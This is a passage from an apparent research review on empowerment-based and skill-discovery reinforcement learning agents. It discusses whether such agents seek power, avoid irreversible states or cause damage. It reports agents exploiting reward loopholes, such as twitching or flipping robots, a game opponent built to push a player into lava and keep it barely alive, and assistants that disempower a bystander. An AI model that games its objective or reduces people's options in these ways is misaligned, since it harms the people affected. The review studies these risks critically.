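Achievements and empowerment did not always rise together. The skill policy's reward is a score for moving in the direction that belongs to its code, minus the average score over many codes. This correction turns the score into an estimate of mutual information, but it also discourages exploration, because it grows as the agent moves further. Suppose there are two skills, left and right, and the score is the distance moved in the skill's own direction. Moving a distance of 3 instead of 1 triples the uncorrected reward,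 but raises the corrected reward only from 0.82 bits to just under 1 bit, the maximum for two skills.

Ji and colleagues therefore leave the correction out for the first 30% of training and phase it in until 80%. In Crafter, an agent that never had the correction did best, with more than 9 achievements, though its scores no longer estimated empowerment. An agent that had it throughout learned far fewer. Even in the main experiment, the correction had only 40% of its full weight after a billion steps. Agents thus accomplished less when the reward measured control more faithfully from the start. Part of the apparent benefit of empowerment probably comes from a simple incentive to go far.

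Some agents also had high empowerment estimates but did little. Ji and colleagues had proved that tiny differences can count as control in continuous worlds, and the ant exploited this loophole in practice. When the classifier was trained strictly on skills that began at the state in question, the ant's policies and classifier settled on tiny movements, which gave a high estimate even though the ant hardly went anywhere. A more flexible classifier gave higher estimates in Ant than the standard version did, but worse behaviour. In AntSoccer, the skills learned with it barely moved the ball, which visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 under the standard version.

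Ji and colleagues use two remedies. They add random noise to the states that the robots' classifier sees, so that it can't rely on differences smaller than the noise. They also restrict the classifier so that each skill is a direction on a learned map and the score depends on how far the agent has moved in that direction. Both remedies push the agent towards large movements. The objective alone rewards a twitching leg just as much, so whether an agent trained this way seeks influence in any ordinary sense depends on these remedies.

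Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an empowerment-maximising agent could also stop seeking more control and remain in a fairly small area, as long as it can switch between many states there. The ant that walks to the centre and stays there behaves like this. In Crafter, the positioning policy has only 100 steps, which is too few to tell whether it would keep accumulating materials or stop once its inventory was full. Belikov proposes an experiment in a world with limited energy, where an agent can't stay in one place indefinitely.

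## Experiments on irreversible states

A skill learner is normally reset at the start of each episode, so entering a trap in one episode doesn't affect the next. Ji and colleagues also began their episodes with a reset in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. To find out what a skill learner does when it can't undo a move, researchers have to change how they train it.

### When a fall ends the episode

Many simulators also end the episode as soon as the robot falls. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate example movements, describes two effects of this rule. The character gets no reward for the rest of the episode, so it has a reason not to fall. It also spends less of its training struggling on the ground and more of it practicing useful movements.

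The first effect depends on the sign of the reward, as with the constant in DIAYN's reward. In a small test world from *DERAIL* (2020), the best policy continues the episode for as long as possible if the reward is +1 per step, and ends it immediately if the reward is −1 per step.

In DIAYN, it matters a lot whether the episode ends when the robot falls. With 50 skills, a robot lying in a spot that no other skill uses can earn up to 5.6 bits per step. If it falls after 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode, it can earn up to about 5,100 bits by lying there for the remaining steps, but it earns none of this if the episode ends at the fall.

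*CIC* (2022) tested DIAYN on a hopper in two simulators. In OpenAI Gym the episode ends when the hopper loses its balance, while in DeepMind Control it always lasts 1,000 steps. DIAYN learned diverse behaviour only in Gym, whereas a curiosity-based method did so in both. An agent that received a constant reward of 1 per step learned to stand and balance, and it scored highest in Gym. These results suggest that much of DIAYN's success with the hopper came from the rule that ends the episode. However, the score was the simulator's own task reward, which is a loose measure of diversity, and the two simulators may differ in other ways.

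*Constrained Skill Discovery* (2024) supports this by comparing several ways of training one four-legged robot. The version with only a skill reward and no rule for ending episodes early performed worst. Adding a rule that ended the episode whenever the robot's body touched the ground was enough for it to learn to walk well. Without something like this rule, the robot could settle into behaviour from which it seldom discovered how to stand up.

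### Learning skills without resets

Xu, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning of Control Primitives*, replaced routine resets with a game between two policies. In their main skill-learning experiment, the two policies took turns controlling a simulated ant:

1. The program draws one of ten skills, and the reset policy follows it for 200 steps.
2. From wherever the ant now is, the task policy has 200 steps to walk it to the centre.
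3. The reset policy receives DIAYN's reward at every step. At the end of the round, it loses half of whatever the task policy earned.
4. The next skill starts where the task policy stopped.

The reset policy therefore learns skills that are easy to tell apart and that leave the ant in difficult places. These skills carried the ant much further than those of DIAYN or DADS, another skill-learning method. Under both older methods, the ant learned to walk short distances in various directions when it had resets, but generally failed to learn meaningful skills without them.

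Xu and colleagues assumed a reversible world, which they call a strong assumption, so this failure doesn't show that agents trained with the older methods got stuck in irreversible states. The one serious accident, flipping the ant over, still ended the episode and carried a 300-point penalty. If the task policy flipped the ant, the reset policy gained from the task policy's loss, so the game rewards the reset policy's skills for setting up accidents.

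In a second experiment, a three-fingered hand had to move an object to the centre of a bin. The method learned about 29% faster than the best earlier one. Much of the improvement remained when Xu and colleagues removed the mutual-information term, which rewards distinguishable skills, and kept only the multiple reset policies, so that term was not the main reason for the gain.

An experiment in *Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2020) suggests another reason why skill learning can fail without resets, even in a world with no traps. Lu and colleagues trained an ant with a version of DADS and drew a new skill every 200, 20, 5 or 1 steps. The skills became less diverse when new ones were drawn more often. If any skill can begin anywhere, the ant's position reveals little about which skill is running.

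Lu and colleagues also studied traps directly in a "volcano" world, where an agent heads for a goal and has to avoid pits that it can't leave. The pits and goals move every 100 steps, which frees a trapped agent, and the researchers counted how often the agent had to be freed this way. The agent learned skills with the DADS reward and then used a planner to choose among them. The skills took the agent around the pits, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the empowerment objective behind DADS.

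The explanation is plausible, because DADS treats a pit differently from DIAYN. Its reward is

log [q(s′|s,z) / average of q(s′|s,zᵢ) over other skills zᵢ],

where q predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the skill. In a pit, every skill leads to the same next state, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero from then on. Suppose an agent can earn 2 bits at each step by choosing among four distinguishable moves. With γ = 0.9, keeping those moves available is worth 20 bits, while spending one of them on entering a pit is worth 2. DIAYN's reward also estimates mutual information, but only the DADS reward depends on what the agent can still change.

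However, the experiment is weak evidence for this mechanism. The agent started with 100,000 demonstrations from an agent that was already trained on the task and had some noise added to its actions. Lu and colleagues say that most skills resembled useful behaviour because of the training data. The planner also maximised the task reward, and every method that planned with a model of the world, including one that used no skills, easily avoided getting stuck. Lu and colleagues also say that they couldn't rely on high-empowerment skills alone for safe behaviour and needed to plan far ahead.

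The hopper results suggest a more modest benefit. After learning from stored data alone, a planner that chose among skills scored 0.84 out of 1 on fast forward hopping, compared with 0.27 for one that chose individual actions. The skills limited the planner to movements whose results its model could predict accurately. The task reward also favoured staying upright, so the scores don't show that a drive for control kept the hopper upright.

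Tests of skill discovery without resets are hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026, which has concentrated on reversibility in reinforcement learning more generally. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring how reversibility affects learning without resets. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes the behaviours that DIAYN learns as "often reversible". This may be true of walking and turning on open ground, but a world with several distinct traps would be a much harder test.

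### Predicting which moves the agent can undo

A designer can also penalise irreversible moves directly, if the agent can recognise them. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a classifier to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. The order is obvious if a vase is whole in one and broken in the other, but not if a robot is on the left in one and on the right in the other. When the classifier predicts the order with high confidence, the program treats the change as irreversible.

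Two methods use this estimate. One subtracts a penalty from the reward after an irreversible move. The other rejects such a move before the agent makes it and draws another action from the policy.

Their theory gives some support for using the classifier. An action's score is the estimated probability that its starting state comes after the state it leads to. With a perfect classifier, the score is at least half the probability that the agent, behaving as it currently does, will return to the starting state, so a score near zero means the agent rarely returns.

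Proving that the agent couldn't get back is harder. If the agent takes every action with probability at least ρ, then an action it can undo in K steps scores at least ρᴷ/2. In one example from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, undoing a push takes 17 moves. Even if the agent chose equally among four directions, the guaranteed score would be only about 3 in 100 billion. The classifier did much better in practice, and its estimates closely matched the truth in Sokoban. With the penalty, the agent consistently solved all 1,000 test levels.

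The balancing experiments show most clearly what the added component does. In one, an agent received no task reward, only penalties for irreversible changes, and learned to keep a pole upright for the full 200 steps. A constant survival bonus can't explain this, because the agent's reward was never positive. However, the simulation stops before a badly leaning pole could recover, which may have helped the classifier.

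Grinsztajn and colleagues filtered a random policy's actions in a longer version of the pole-balancing task, which ran for up to 50,000 steps. They trained the filter on random runs that averaged only 20 steps. With a well-chosen threshold, the random policy balanced the pole seemingly without limit, while two standard learning agents reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. A random policy has no objective, so the filter alone explains the result. In another environment, the filter kept an agent from trampling any grass throughout training, although the agent learned its task more slowly.

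Avoiding irreversible moves can conflict with keeping options open. A one-way door into a much larger building would give an agent more options, but the filter would stop the agent from using it. The penalty also applies only when the agent enters a pit, because nothing changes afterwards that would make a later step look irreversible. A DIAYN skill that earns reward in a pit for the rest of the episode might therefore accept a small penalty for entering. *Learning to Undo* points out two further weaknesses: the classifier compares observations within a fixed window of time, and a single threshold has to suit every situation.

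*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar classifier to check whether the agent is already stuck, so that the agent can ask a person to intervene. This limits the damage from a mistake but gives the agent no reason of its own to avoid one.

### Rewarding continued variety

The *maximum occupancy principle* makes variety itself the goal. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as the expected value of

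Σₜ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ)],

where the first term measures how varied the agent's actions are and the second how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set the importance of each. In an absorbing state with only one available action, both terms are zero forever, so the agent avoids it without needing a separate reward for survival.

In the world with two pits, a hall and four rooms, each action leads to a different state. The formula with α = 1 and β = 0 therefore equals the sum of one-step mutual information that Leibfried and colleagues studied. As a result, a far-sighted agent almost never enters a pit.

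The two objectives differ if the agent can still choose actions inside a pit. Suppose it has four actions there, none of which has any effect. The mutual information between its actions and the next state is zero, but choosing among them at random gives 2 bits of variety per step. Outside the pits, the agent can average at most about 1.7 bits per step, so an agent that values varied actions would prefer the pit.

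A small change to the formula can also stop the agent from avoiding irreversible states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the agent no longer favours states with many actions if the formula measures variety relative to a default policy. If the default is to choose every available action equally often, an agent that follows it earns the maximum score of zero everywhere, including in a pit. Such an agent would fall into a pit half the time at the start of the eight-state world.

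In one experiment, an agent used up energy as it moved and had to visit food sources to survive. The maximum-occupancy agent explored all four rooms and went straight to food when its energy ran low. An agent that maximised its empowerment five steps ahead kept alternating between the middle of a room and a food source. In another experiment, in which a predator chased the agent, the maximum-occupancy agent ran around an obstacle in both directions about equally often, while an agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise about 90% of the time.

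These comparisons show a difference in variety but not in survival, because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues adjusted the randomness of the reward-seeking agents so that they lived about as long as the maximum-occupancy agents. Giving weight to unpredictable results can shorten an agent's life. In a cart-and-pole experiment, this weighting drew the agent towards a noisy area where its controls sometimes failed.

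They also trained a simulated quadruped with α = 1 and β = 0, and it learned to stay up and walk around. They had made falling an absorbing state. This ending rule was again essential, because a fallen quadruped could otherwise keep moving its legs at random and collect the same kind of reward. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the idea to agents that can't observe everything. These agents switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and what they believe about the world.

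### The missing comparison

The strongest experimental evidence that agents avoid irreversible states comes from setups with rules that end the episode, or with penalties or filters that designers added. The evidence that the mutual-information term alone can produce this avoidance is mostly mathematical. It applies to versions that reward continued control, like DADS, and much less to DIAYN, which can reward a robot for lying somewhere recognisable. The volcano experiment fits the mathematics, but the demonstrations could have produced the same skills. The survival behaviour in Crafter is also inconclusive, because a positive reward at every step could explain it.

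Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would separate these causes. It would train the same skill learner in the same world under four conditions: with and without resets, and with and without an added reward for potential empowerment. The world should contain several traps that the classifier can tell apart, so that different skills can use different ones. Falling into a trap shouldn't end the episode, and the agents shouldn't learn from demonstrations.

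In the runs without resets, when a skill causes a fall, the learning algorithm has to include the reward that later skills lose as a result when it evaluates that skill. The researchers would also need many separate runs, because an agent that gets trapped early provides little further data.

In the eight-state world, a bonus for potential empowerment reduced falls into the pits from 25% of episodes to just under 5%. If a trained agent showed a similar drop with resets in place, the added reward would be responsible. If an agent without the bonus also avoided traps once the researchers removed resets, then the loss of later opportunities for control would be enough to make it avoid them. If that agent kept falling in, the researchers could move it to safe ground and test its skills there. Poor skills would suggest that it had failed to learn. If its skills were good but it still entered traps,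 that would suggest the objective was the cause.

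## Reports of dangerous and destructive skills, and attempts to prevent them

Researchers who train robots without a task often report that some of the skills the robots learn are dangerous. The robots roll along the ground, flip onto their backs or enter areas the researchers marked as hazardous. Whether these reports are evidence of power-seeking depends on why the robots learn these skills and what the researchers measured.

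### Why damage can earn reward

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that mutual information does not change if a function f relabels the states without merging any of them:

I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z).

They use this to explain why agents trained on mutual information have no reason to travel far. It also explains why these agents are indifferent to harm, since every set of skills keeps the same score if f swaps "intact vase" and "broken vase".

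Skills that do permanent damage can even score higher than skills with reversible effects, because the agent doesn't have to maintain the damage. Suppose a robot has two skills, and a classifier tries to tell which one is running from one random moment of a 1,000-step episode. In one room the classifier sees only a ball, which one skill pushes to the left and the other to the right. The ball tends to roll back, so it is on the intended side only 80% of the time, and the skills score 0.28 bits. In another room the classifier sees only a vase, which one skill smashes after ten steps and the other leaves alone. The classifier can mistake the first skill for the second only during those ten steps, so the skills score 0.96 bits.

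The objective doesn't favour damage as such. If the robot could hold the ball still, the ball would distinguish its skills nearly as well as the vase. Smashing the vase also only separates the skills that smash it from those that don't, so a robot with fifty skills needs many other differences. If the classifier's input doesn't include the vase, the robot gets no reward for smashing it, but no penalty for knocking it over on the way to somewhere else.

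### What the robots did

Agents trained only to maximise mutual information often do too little to cause much damage. Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021), in *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, trained the half cheetah with DIAYN and found that many skills made it hold a pose and shake slightly. The classifier still recognised six such skills with over 90% accuracy. Eysenbach and colleagues had found that the same robot learned to run and flip with the same objective, so the outcome depends a good deal on the details of training.

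The learned skills also mostly left objects alone. Park and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm beside an object on a table, and the skills from DIAYN and DADS moved the arm but not the object. In a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening a microwave, DIAYN's skills completed 4 on average and DADS's skills completed none.

Park and colleagues' method, CSD, completed about 10 kitchen tasks. It gives more reward for changes that the agent's current skills seldom produce, and less once those changes become common. This is a sensible way to teach an agent to lift a kettle, but if the kitchen contained breakable plates, the reward would also favour breaking the first one, because that would be a very rare change.

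The dangerous movements come mostly from methods like CSD, which reward distance as well as distinguishability. The best known is METRA, which Seohong Park, Oleh Rybkin and Sergey Levine introduced in 2023. It learns a map φ on which states one time step apart lie at most one unit apart, and each skill code z is a direction on the map. The reward for moving from state s to s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

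which adds up over an episode to the distance travelled in direction z. Rolling earns as much as walking if it covers as much of the map.

In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) found that a cheetah trained from images with METRA flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, found that METRA's four-legged robot moved mainly by rolling. These are the clearest measurements of risky behaviour, but they come from agents that maximise distance on a learned map rather than mutual information, so they can't show what a pure skill learner would do.

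The experiments also measure flips rather than damage, because a simulated robot doesn't break when it lands on its back. Whether a flip is a fault depends on what the robot is for. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) includes backflips by the cheetah and the hopper among the skills its method discovered with human guidance.

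Other reports of danger are motivations for the research, not findings. Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues write in *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) that skills learned without a task tend to be "overly aggressive or unsafe" for real hardware. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana illustrate the problem in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) with a drawing of a humanoid robot carrying a glass of water on its back. The concern is reasonable, since rewarding skills for being different does not limit the force on a joint. But neither the remark nor the drawing shows how often such behaviour occurs.

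### Hazards that cost the agent nothing

The hazardous areas in these experiments are usually ordinary ground that the researchers labeled hazardous. Kim and colleagues labeled the left half of the world hazardous and the right half safe, then scored each agent +1 for safe states it covered and −1 for hazardous ones. METRA's agents explored both halves. Yang and colleagues labeled the right side hazardous for the cheetah and the bottom-left area hazardous for the four-legged robot.

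An agent that enters one of these areas moves there just as it does elsewhere, and the score of −1 appears only in the researchers' evaluation. The agent is never told to avoid these areas, so entering them is not evidence of how it would treat a real danger. A real pit would stop the robot from moving and so reduce the reward under METRA, whose agent might learn to avoid the pit without guidance. DIAYN's agent might not, because it can earn reward by lying in a pit that no other skill uses.

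### Multiplying the reward by a judgement

Kim and colleagues' remedy, DoDont, begins with eight short videos, four of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable. A network learns to tell the two apart and gives each movement a score between 0 and 1. DoDont multiplies METRA's reward by this score. Suppose rolling would cover 100 units of the map and running 60. If the network scores rolling 0.1 and running 0.9, rolling earns 10 and running earns 54.

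With this change, the four-legged robot learned to run upright in every direction, although the videos showed only a few. It also covered more ground than METRA's rolling robot. Adding the score to the reward worked less well than multiplying the two, at every weight Kim and colleagues tried. For the cheetah, a hand-written reward for running minus a penalty for flipping did not work properly either, apparently because ordinary running sometimes triggered the penalty.

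Yang and colleagues' method, FoG, uses a general-purpose AI model instead of the videos. When the program has the robot's joint angles and position, ChatGPT or Claude writes a short function that detects the unwanted behaviour, for example by checking whether the cheetah has tilted by more than 90 degrees. When the program has only images, CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, compares each image with one description of a robot flipping over and another of a robot standing normally. The program keeps the METRA reward if the description of normal standing fits better, and otherwise sets it to zero.

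FoG's cheetah flipped least often of all the agents that learned to move around, and it covered about as much ground as METRA's. DoDont did worse here than in its original tests, flipping in more than 35% of episodes. Its network based its scores on the colour of the floor instead of the robot's posture, and it gave high scores to bad behaviour that was not in its training data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DoDont, because Kim and colleagues had used a plain floor for the videos and had given the policy the robot's exact state.

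Multiplying the reward by zero removes the incentive to flip but doesn't penalise flipping. METRA's reward is negative when the robot moves against its assigned direction, so multiplying by zero also removes that penalty. In a test with the four-legged robot, multiplying by zero reduced flips to less than 20%, but the robot almost always stayed near its starting point. Multiplying by 0.1 eliminated the flips, and the robot explored much more. Yang and colleagues conclude that multiplying by zero had discouraged exploration.

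FoG also struggled to follow more than one instruction at once. When Yang and colleagues asked the cheetah to avoid both flipping and the right side of the world, it stopped flipping but still went to the right.

*COLLIE* uses the same kind of multiplier but collects the judgements during training. A person labels short pieces of behaviour as good, neutral or bad, and the program selects pieces to label that differ from those already labelled. It estimates a multiplier between 0 and 2 for any other state from the nearest labelled states on the learned map. A state at distance 0.5 from a good example, 2 from a neutral one and 3 from a bad one gets a multiplier of 1.70. Swapping the good and bad examples gives a multiplier of 0.30.

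This requires few labels because the method assumes that successive states are about equally desirable. That assumption is reasonable when a robot is walking towards a hazardous area, but it is false when a vase breaks, because a single time step separates a good state from a bad one and the map places the two at most one unit apart. Labels are therefore most likely to spread to the wrong states when damage is sudden and permanent.

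### Learning what people prefer

Hussonnois and colleagues' 2025 method, HaSD, adds a second reward instead of multiplying the first. A person sees two pieces of behaviour and chooses the better one. A network learns a reward r from many such choices, on the assumption that the probability of choosing the first piece is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the two pieces. If they are 3 and 1, the person chooses the first 88% of the time. The agent trains on α times this learned reward plus an ordinary skill reward from LSD, an earlier method that rewards distance. A higher α gives safer but less varied skills.

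In the main test, an agent starts in the middle of a round room with four hazardous regions. After the agent has learned its skills, a controller uses them to reach goals elsewhere in the room, without any information about the hazards.

| How the agent learned its skills | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, variety second | 68.9% | 3.9 |

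HaSD nearly halves the safety cost of LSD and is almost as useful, but its cost is still well above zero. The safest agent pursued variety only after it had satisfied the preferences, and it reached far fewer goals.

In their instructions for choosing α, rather than in their experiments, Hussonnois and colleagues note that α must not be negative, because the agent would then discover skills "contrary to human values". If the learned reward is −2 for a path through a hazard and +1 for a path around it, multiplying by an α of −1 changes these to +2 and −1. The agent would then seek out the hazards that the feedback was meant to teach it to avoid, which would be worse than a rolling cheetah's indifference to harm.

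One version of HaSD lets the user choose α after training. When α is zero, its skills cross the hazardous regions much as LSD's do. The trained policy can therefore still behave unsafely, and α alone controls whether it does.

Most of the preferences in these experiments came from a program that knew where the hazards were. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD was no safer than LSD. The researchers also supplied 1,400 comparisons themselves, which took an hour and gave results similar to those from the program's preferences.

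Their 2026 method uses labels instead of comparisons. A person assigns each piece of behaviour to a category, such as running, or marks it as irrelevant, and the agent earns reward for skills in the relevant categories. In a flat world with up to 16 target areas, this covered the targets much better than comparisons did. In a test where the researchers again served as the human participants, human and simulated labels differed 30% of the time, partly because people judged borderline cases differently.

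Labels are better suited to finding useful skills than to preventing harm. The irrelevant category contains both dangerous behaviour and harmless fidgeting, so the agent has no particular reason to avoid the dangerous behaviour. A person might also label a reckless run simply as running.

### Learning on a real robot

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, for five hours. Because falls could damage the robot, they added a constraint to their training method, URSA. At each step the robot receives a penalty of 0.7 minus a score for how upright it is, and the discounted total for every skill has to stay at or below zero. When a skill violates this limit, the program shifts weight away from speed and variety until the robot mostly practises staying upright. The program also never adds behaviour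 from an unsafe state to its collection of skills.

The robot learned a wide range of gaits. In simulation, its joint positions were about four times as varied as those of robots trained by two other methods. When the researchers disabled joints or whole legs, the robot could try different gaits until one worked, and it did better than the alternatives in three of five real-world tests.

The constraint limits an average, so it allows some falls. If the uprightness score runs from 0 to 1, a fully upright robot earns a credit of 0.3 per step and a fully overturned one uses up 0.7. A skill could then spend up to 30% of its discounted time upside down and still satisfy the limit. In a second experiment the cost can't go below zero, which removes the credit. The results cover variety, speed and recovery, but not how many falls the constraint prevented. URSA also rewards the robot for moving forward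 or holding a good posture, so the robot isn't trained only for control.

Cathomen and colleagues avoided the risk of damage during learning by training in simulation and then transferring the skills to a real four-legged robot. They penalised high joint forces and speeds in all skills. They added a separate reward for standing calmly, and an operator can adjust its weight to make the robot more cautious without retraining it.

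### Harms that nobody specified

Each remedy depends on someone describing the harm, or the acceptable alternative, in some form.

| Source | What people have to supply | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Videos of good and bad behaviour from the same simulator | Little in the running test, where it covered more ground |
| Yang and colleagues | A description of one good and one bad behaviour | Most exploration, in the strictest test with the four-legged robot |
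| Hussonnois and colleagues, comparisons | Many choices between pieces of behaviour | More variety as α rises |
| Hussonnois and colleagues, labels | A fixed list of relevant categories | Skills outside those categories |
| Grillotti and colleagues | A numerical limit on posture | Any skill that requires being overturned for long |

For a simple, known hazard, a hand-written reward worked at least as well as learned methods. Kim and colleagues, and later Yang and colleagues, gave METRA a reward of 1 on safe ground and 0 on hazardous ground, and it avoided the hazard better than their own learned methods did. The learned methods are more useful when the harm is hard to write as a formula.

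A harder test would involve harm that the designers had not thought of. Kim and colleagues' running experiment comes closest, because the robot learned not to roll even though the undesirable videos showed only random movements. But the desirable videos showed running, so the designers had already specified what the robot should do instead. The failure that Yang and colleagues found is more worrying, because the network rated bad behaviour as acceptable when that behaviour was missing from its examples.

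Feedback during training could help in principle, since a person can object to a harm after seeing it for the first time. Hussonnois and colleagues give this as a reason for their 2025 approach. In their hazard experiments, though, the simulated person knew the hazards from the start, so the experiments did not test unforeseen harms. Objecting to a harm after seeing it also can't prevent the first instance, such as the first broken vase.

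A fair test would need two teams. One would fill a simulated house with things that can break, spill or catch fire. The other would supply videos, descriptions or preferences to guide the agent, without knowing what the first team had chosen. The first team would then count the damage the agent does with and without this guidance.

### Indifference and power-seeking

A power-seeking agent would also cause damage, but in a different pattern. Suppose a robot can reach any of four positions and can smash a vase along the way. While the vase is intact, eight outcomes are possible (four positions, with the vase intact or broken), so the robot's potential empowerment is 3 bits. A skill learner with eight skills uses all eight outcomes, so it smashes the vase in half of its episodes. Once the vase is broken, only four outcomes remain, and potential empowerment falls to 2 bits.

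An empowerment-maximising agent would leave a vase intact, but only to keep the option of smashing it. If someone replaced the vase with an unbreakable one, the agent would lose a bit of empowerment. The same agent would break down a door if that brought enough new rooms within its horizon. An agent that causes damage when this gives it more options, but not when it would leave it with fewer, would be evidence of power-seeking. An agent indifferent to its options would cause damage in both cases, as long as the results were easy to tell apart.

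The experiments with rolling and flipping robots don't test whether agents seek power or preserve options. They measure flips, hazard costs and the area covered, but don't compare the robot's options before and after. A cheetah robot on its back probably has less control than one on its feet, so flipping may be closer to the opposite of power-seeking. The experiments are good evidence that a reward for variety or distance doesn't protect anything the designer has left out of it. Health was excluded from the Crafter objective as a precaution against similar harm.

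Behaviour that looks like resistance to human control can have a simpler cause. Cathomen and colleagues found that their robots tended to "lock in" to the first skill of an episode, continuing with it even after an operator selected another. They suspect that the policy had learned to infer the skill from the robot's current state, so that a robot already in a rewarding position stayed there whatever the new command. Changing the skill several times within each training episode made the robots respond to new commands.

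## Experiments with several agents: whose options are preserved

The worry about power-seeking is mostly about power over people, but most of the agents described so far were alone in their worlds. An agent can reduce a second agent's options even if its objective does not include the second agent. For example, in the world where a one-cell doorway joins two nine-cell rooms, an agent that looks five steps ahead does best in the doorway. A second agent at the centre of a room can normally reach 13 cells in five steps. When the first agent stands in the doorway, the second can reach only nine, and its empowerment falls from 3.7 bits to 3.2.

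Whether one agent's control reduces another's depends on the environment they share. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, note that some situations resemble zero-sum games, in which one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it. The presence of other agents can also increase an agent's empowerment. In one model they describe, agents sense only how many others are nearby in each direction. An agent on its own has nothing to sense, while an agent in a dense crowd can't move, and the agents evolved to form structures that balance having neighbours to sense with having room to move.

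*Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) suggests that agents that rebuild their world for their own benefit could also help each other, like insects building a hive. This works best if the agents have similar bodies, unlike those of the climber, the flyer and the agent that can't climb in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*.

### Pendulums and flocks

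Empowerment measures how much information actions carry about the future, so when agents share a world, its form depends on whose actions and whose future are measured. A selfish agent maximises the information its actions carry about its own future. An agent that wants influence maximises the information its actions carry about another agent's future. A helper maximises the information the other agent's actions carry about that agent's own future.

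Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, compared selfish agents with helpers. They treat everyone else's actions as interference, like other conversations on a crossed telephone line. In the simplest case, with one action and one sensor reading, an agent's empowerment is

E = ½ log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference)),

where the signal is the strength of the agent's effect on its own future, the noise is the error in its sensor, and the interference is the effect of the other agents' actions. With a signal of 3, noise of 1 and no interference, the agent has 1 bit. If another agent adds interference of 2, this falls to half a bit. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to reduce other agents' influence over *its* future, but the formula doesn't reward it for reducing their influence over their own.

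The program measures empowerment by working out how each agent would best spread its effort given what the others might do, and repeating this until no agent could do better by changing its plan alone. Each agent then takes the action that most increases its own empowerment, assuming the others do nothing. The agents do not learn, because the program already contains the rules of their world.

In the first experiment, an elastic tendon linked the tips of two pendulums. Each agent had a motor at its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. If the stronger agent instead maximised the weaker one's empowerment, the weaker one could reach positions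 it could not have reached alone.

The strong pendulum's dominance over the weak one is the closest thing in these experiments to one self-interested agent gaining power over another. But the tendon connects the two, so the strong pendulum can hardly move without pulling the weak one along. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent would make a separate effort to restrain another.

The second experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Each agent could also steer, and its empowerment measured its control over its own heading. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, the flock soon moved in one direction and they lost most of their control. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much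 higher.

Shah and colleagues then made 99 agents in a flock of 100 maximise the empowerment of a single leader. The 99 lined up with each other and the leader moved against them. The leader's empowerment rose, but the helpers gave up their own freedom of direction to raise it. In this world, selfish agents preserved the group's options better than agents helping a single leader.

These patterns also depend on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues mention earlier agents that flocked in the same direction when they tried to keep many different *views* within reach.

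### A game character that keeps its victim alive

In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) built a computer-controlled opponent whose objective includes harm to the player. It looks three steps ahead and scores each action as half its own empowerment, minus half the player's, plus a tenth of its influence over what the player senses. On a platform surrounded by lava, it blocked the player's movements. When the researchers let it push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When they added a tile that restores health, it pushed the player off so it could use the tile.

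When the opponent was able to heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but then healed the player just enough to prevent death, leaving the player too weak to return to the platform. When the researchers reduced the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, it let the player die. An agent that seeks control can have a reason to keep others alive, because they give it something to control. This fits Gallow's point that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, but it is hardly reassuring, since the player survived with almost no options.

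The opponent's cruelty is not evidence that a drive for control produces cruelty, because the designers made reducing the player's empowerment part of the objective. A more relevant test would set the weight on the player's empowerment to zero and measure how much harm remained. Guckelsberger and colleagues report no such test, and they describe selected episodes rather than how often each behaviour occurred.

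### Assistants that help one person at another's expense

An assistant that maximises someone else's empowerment can also take options away from a third person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walk to their own goals, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. The assistant doesn't know these goals, and its reward at each step is the user's effective empowerment, measured three steps ahead.

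After training the assistant, the researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They also trained assistants that worked out the user's goal and helped with that instead. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts and shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

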